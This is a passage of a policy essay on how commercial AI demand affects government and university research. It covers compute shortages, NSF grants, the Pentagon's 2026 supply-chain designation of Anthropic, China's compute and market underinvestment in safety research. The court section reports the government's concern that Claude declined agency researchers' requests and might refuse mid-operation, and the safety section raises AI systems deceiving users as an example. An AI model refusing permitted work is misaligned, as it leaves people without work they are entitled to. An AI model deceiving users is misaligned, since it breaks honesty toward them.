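The gap in chips is enormous. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. The figures probably come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed researchers about which chips they could use, how many and for how long. According to the NSF workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a university's shared cluster typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs, and researchers often wait a long time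 to use them. The largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Universities have largely stopped building the most powerful AI models. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

If companies bought less compute, universities would probably have more in the short run, because chip factories can't expand quickly and companies can outbid almost anyone. The effect over a longer period is less clear, because commercial customers pay for new factories and better chips, as the air force once did, and universities can buy those chips too. A university's compute may therefore have grown even while its share of the world's total shrank.

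Median research spending at American computing departments that award doctorates also rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or roughly a fifth after inflation. In the latest year, however, nearly all the growth was at the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it hardly changed at the 25th percentile and below.

Government decisions explain part of the shortage. The NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national systems that the NSF supports. Companies didn't cause the drop in grants or the uneven use of these systems.

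The argument is stronger for staff. Specialists take years to train, most new AI PhDs already join companies, and government pay scales can't match what companies offer. In the earlier worked example on wages, the laboratories with fixed budgets lost the most people when a large employer started hiring, and the same would happen if that employer were a company. But high pay may also attract more students to AI. Measuring the net loss of people from universities would require records of individual careers.

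So the claim is probably right about specialists and the compute for training very large models, at least for now. It does not apply to fields such as nuclear warhead or submarine reactor design, where few companies compete with the government for people and a sudden military programme could still take them from civilian work.

### What the state can still do

A government that is no longer the main customer can still buy, subsidise, restrict or compel, but each of these now works differently.

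Government purchasing gives officials less influence than it used to. A chip maker that lost the government's orders in 1963 would have lost almost its entire market, whereas a large AI company that loses a Pentagon contract can keep selling to its other customers. The government can still be the first customer for products that nobody else wants yet.

Subsidies can pay for work that companies or universities would not otherwise do. In 1988 the US government began contributing $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium whose 14 member companies added $150 million. A similar subsidy could buy computing time for universities. The NSF's pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. While chips are scarce, though, higher prices will absorb part of any new subsidy.

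Restrictions can hurt a country's own civilian users. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed to stop Japanese firms from selling memory chips at very low prices. American computer makers then struggled to get enough chips. The chip industry blamed the shortage on the earlier low prices, which had driven American firms out of the business. Today's limits on selling AI chips to China might instead leave more chips for American buyers, but they also reduce the revenue that chip makers use to fund new designs.

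A government's strongest option is to compel companies. The Defense Production Act lets officials put military orders ahead of civilian ones, but it is much less clear that they can use it to change how a company's product works.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either, but refused to let a company set the terms. AP reported that Anthropic was also the only leading AI company that had not supplied its technology to a new internal military network.

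In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to allow unrestricted military use or lose its contract. Officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from military contracts.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the military could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too risky to use. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. A company can also refuse an order for a product it doesn't make, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not make a version of Claude without safeguards. That Thursday, the Pentagon's spokesman mentioned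 only cancellation and the supply-chain designation.

Anthropic did not give way. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. He used two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations, arguing that they were illegal and violated its constitutional rights. The courts have reached opposite results:

| | Military procurement law (Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
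|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the company have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that the Pentagon's fear only had to be reasonable under the 2018 law, and did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad intent. The government showed that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their questions. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the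 law also required a hostile motive.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported it in a brief on 20 October, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed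 rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic could refuse because it had civilian customers, but the designation also affects some of them. The Pentagon has told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from systems they supply to the government. The military also loses a supplier whose newest models it still wants, according to the former officials.

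The effect on safety work could be more serious. The former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The military also has a reasonable worry, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will execute commands. A contract that precisely listed the forbidden uses might satisfy both sides, but the Pentagon rejected any limits set by companies.

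### The June 2026 directives

Presidents can order the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but the orders don't provide the money to do it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on rapid AI adoption and cyber defence across the government. Three days later, a national security memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI.

In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains why the money might not follow. The armed forces buy most AI software for their headquarters from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, had drained those accounts. In May the Pentagon put the cost so far at $29 billion and said the figure was incomplete. The navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours.

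On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence. The defence request had $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion to replace munitions, but nothing specifically for the software the directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells military planning software, and acknowledges its interest in the funding. The missing budget line also doesn't prove that the software would go unfunded, because relief for the operations accounts could free money for it. But the budget squeeze shows that a programme can be a priority in the president's directives without first claim on any account. In this case, the competition for money came mostly from the war rather than from civilian research.

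### China's approach

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces use commercial technology and companies use military research. President Xi Jinping has chaired a commission to oversee it since 2017. The existence of the policy doesn't show how well it works in practice, and the best evidence on government contracts and commercial AI in China comes from police contracts.

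*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. A company that works for the police may have to take engineers off its commercial products. But it also gets access to surveillance video, and it can use that video, or algorithms trained on it, in software for shops. The net effect on commercial software depends on which effect is larger.

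The economists identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared companies' product releases before and after their first contract. The two groups had released software at similar rates before the contracts, but companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-scarce ones. They also produced more software for the government, so the data seem to have more than made up for the engineers' time that government work took up.

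The economists compared two kinds of contract, so their results don't show whether companies gained from working for the police at all, or whether competitors without contracts lost sales or staff. The program they used to sort products into commercial and government software identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Military contracts may also help less than police ones, because sonar recordings are of little use to a shop and the armed forces are more likely than the police to keep their data secret.

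Chips are a bigger constraint in China than data. In the Epoch AI article *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the computers could use, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They put its computing power at about that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

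The site will grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but US export controls limit its chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

China's total compute is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. A second estimate by a different method gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only to within a factor of ten. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

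Scarcity makes the older kind of crowding out more likely in China. If its armed forces wanted a cluster the size of Colossus 2, they would need about 40% of all the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Civilian companies would find that very hard to replace, since they can't simply order more of the best chips from abroad. They also have less to spend than their American counterparts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $102 billion in capital spending by China's main AI companies in 2026, compared with $764 billion by five American ones.

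Joint development could reduce the loss if a military cluster also ran civilian work. The Horinger site probably serves many kinds of customer already, but satellite photographs can't show who is using the chips.

### What markets do not buy

Commercial demand can finance data centres on a scale that few governments would consider, but it does not pay for all the research a country needs. A company bears the whole cost of a research project if it fails, but competitors may copy the result and share the profits if it succeeds. Slomovic notes that companies therefore tend to spend less on research than would be best for society.

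This problem is worst in basic research, because nobody knows which products it will lead to or who will sell them. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, was an exception. Its solid-state physics programme, which began in the 1930s, led to the transistor in 1947. AT&T was so large that it could expect to use many of the discoveries itself. The biggest AI companies may pay for some basic research for the same reason.

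Other firms gained from the transistor partly because of government antitrust pressure on AT&T. The company settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing, among other things, to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone. Without that pressure, it might have kept more of the benefit for itself.

Safety research has a similar problem. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on a way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its user. The method would prevent $200 million of harm if every developer adopted it, but it would bring the company only $10 million in extra sales. The company would lose $10 million on the research, although society would gain $180 million. The company might win more customers by keeping the method secret, but other developers' users would go without the protection.

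Markets give companies a reason to provide some safety. Customers don't want an AI system that deletes their files or insults their clients, so a company that prevents this can expect to sell more. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with its system. In Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its compute, a regulator has to require a larger share for safety.

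Universities and public agencies could do more of this work, but they would need chips, staff and access to the models. Allen and Taufer worry that researchers will choose topics that attract money, and that short deadlines favour institutions that already have large teams. The Genesis Mission call gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. According to the NSF workshop report, researchers can pay to send questions to a commercial model but can't get the model itself. This lets them record what the model does, but not look inside it to find out why.
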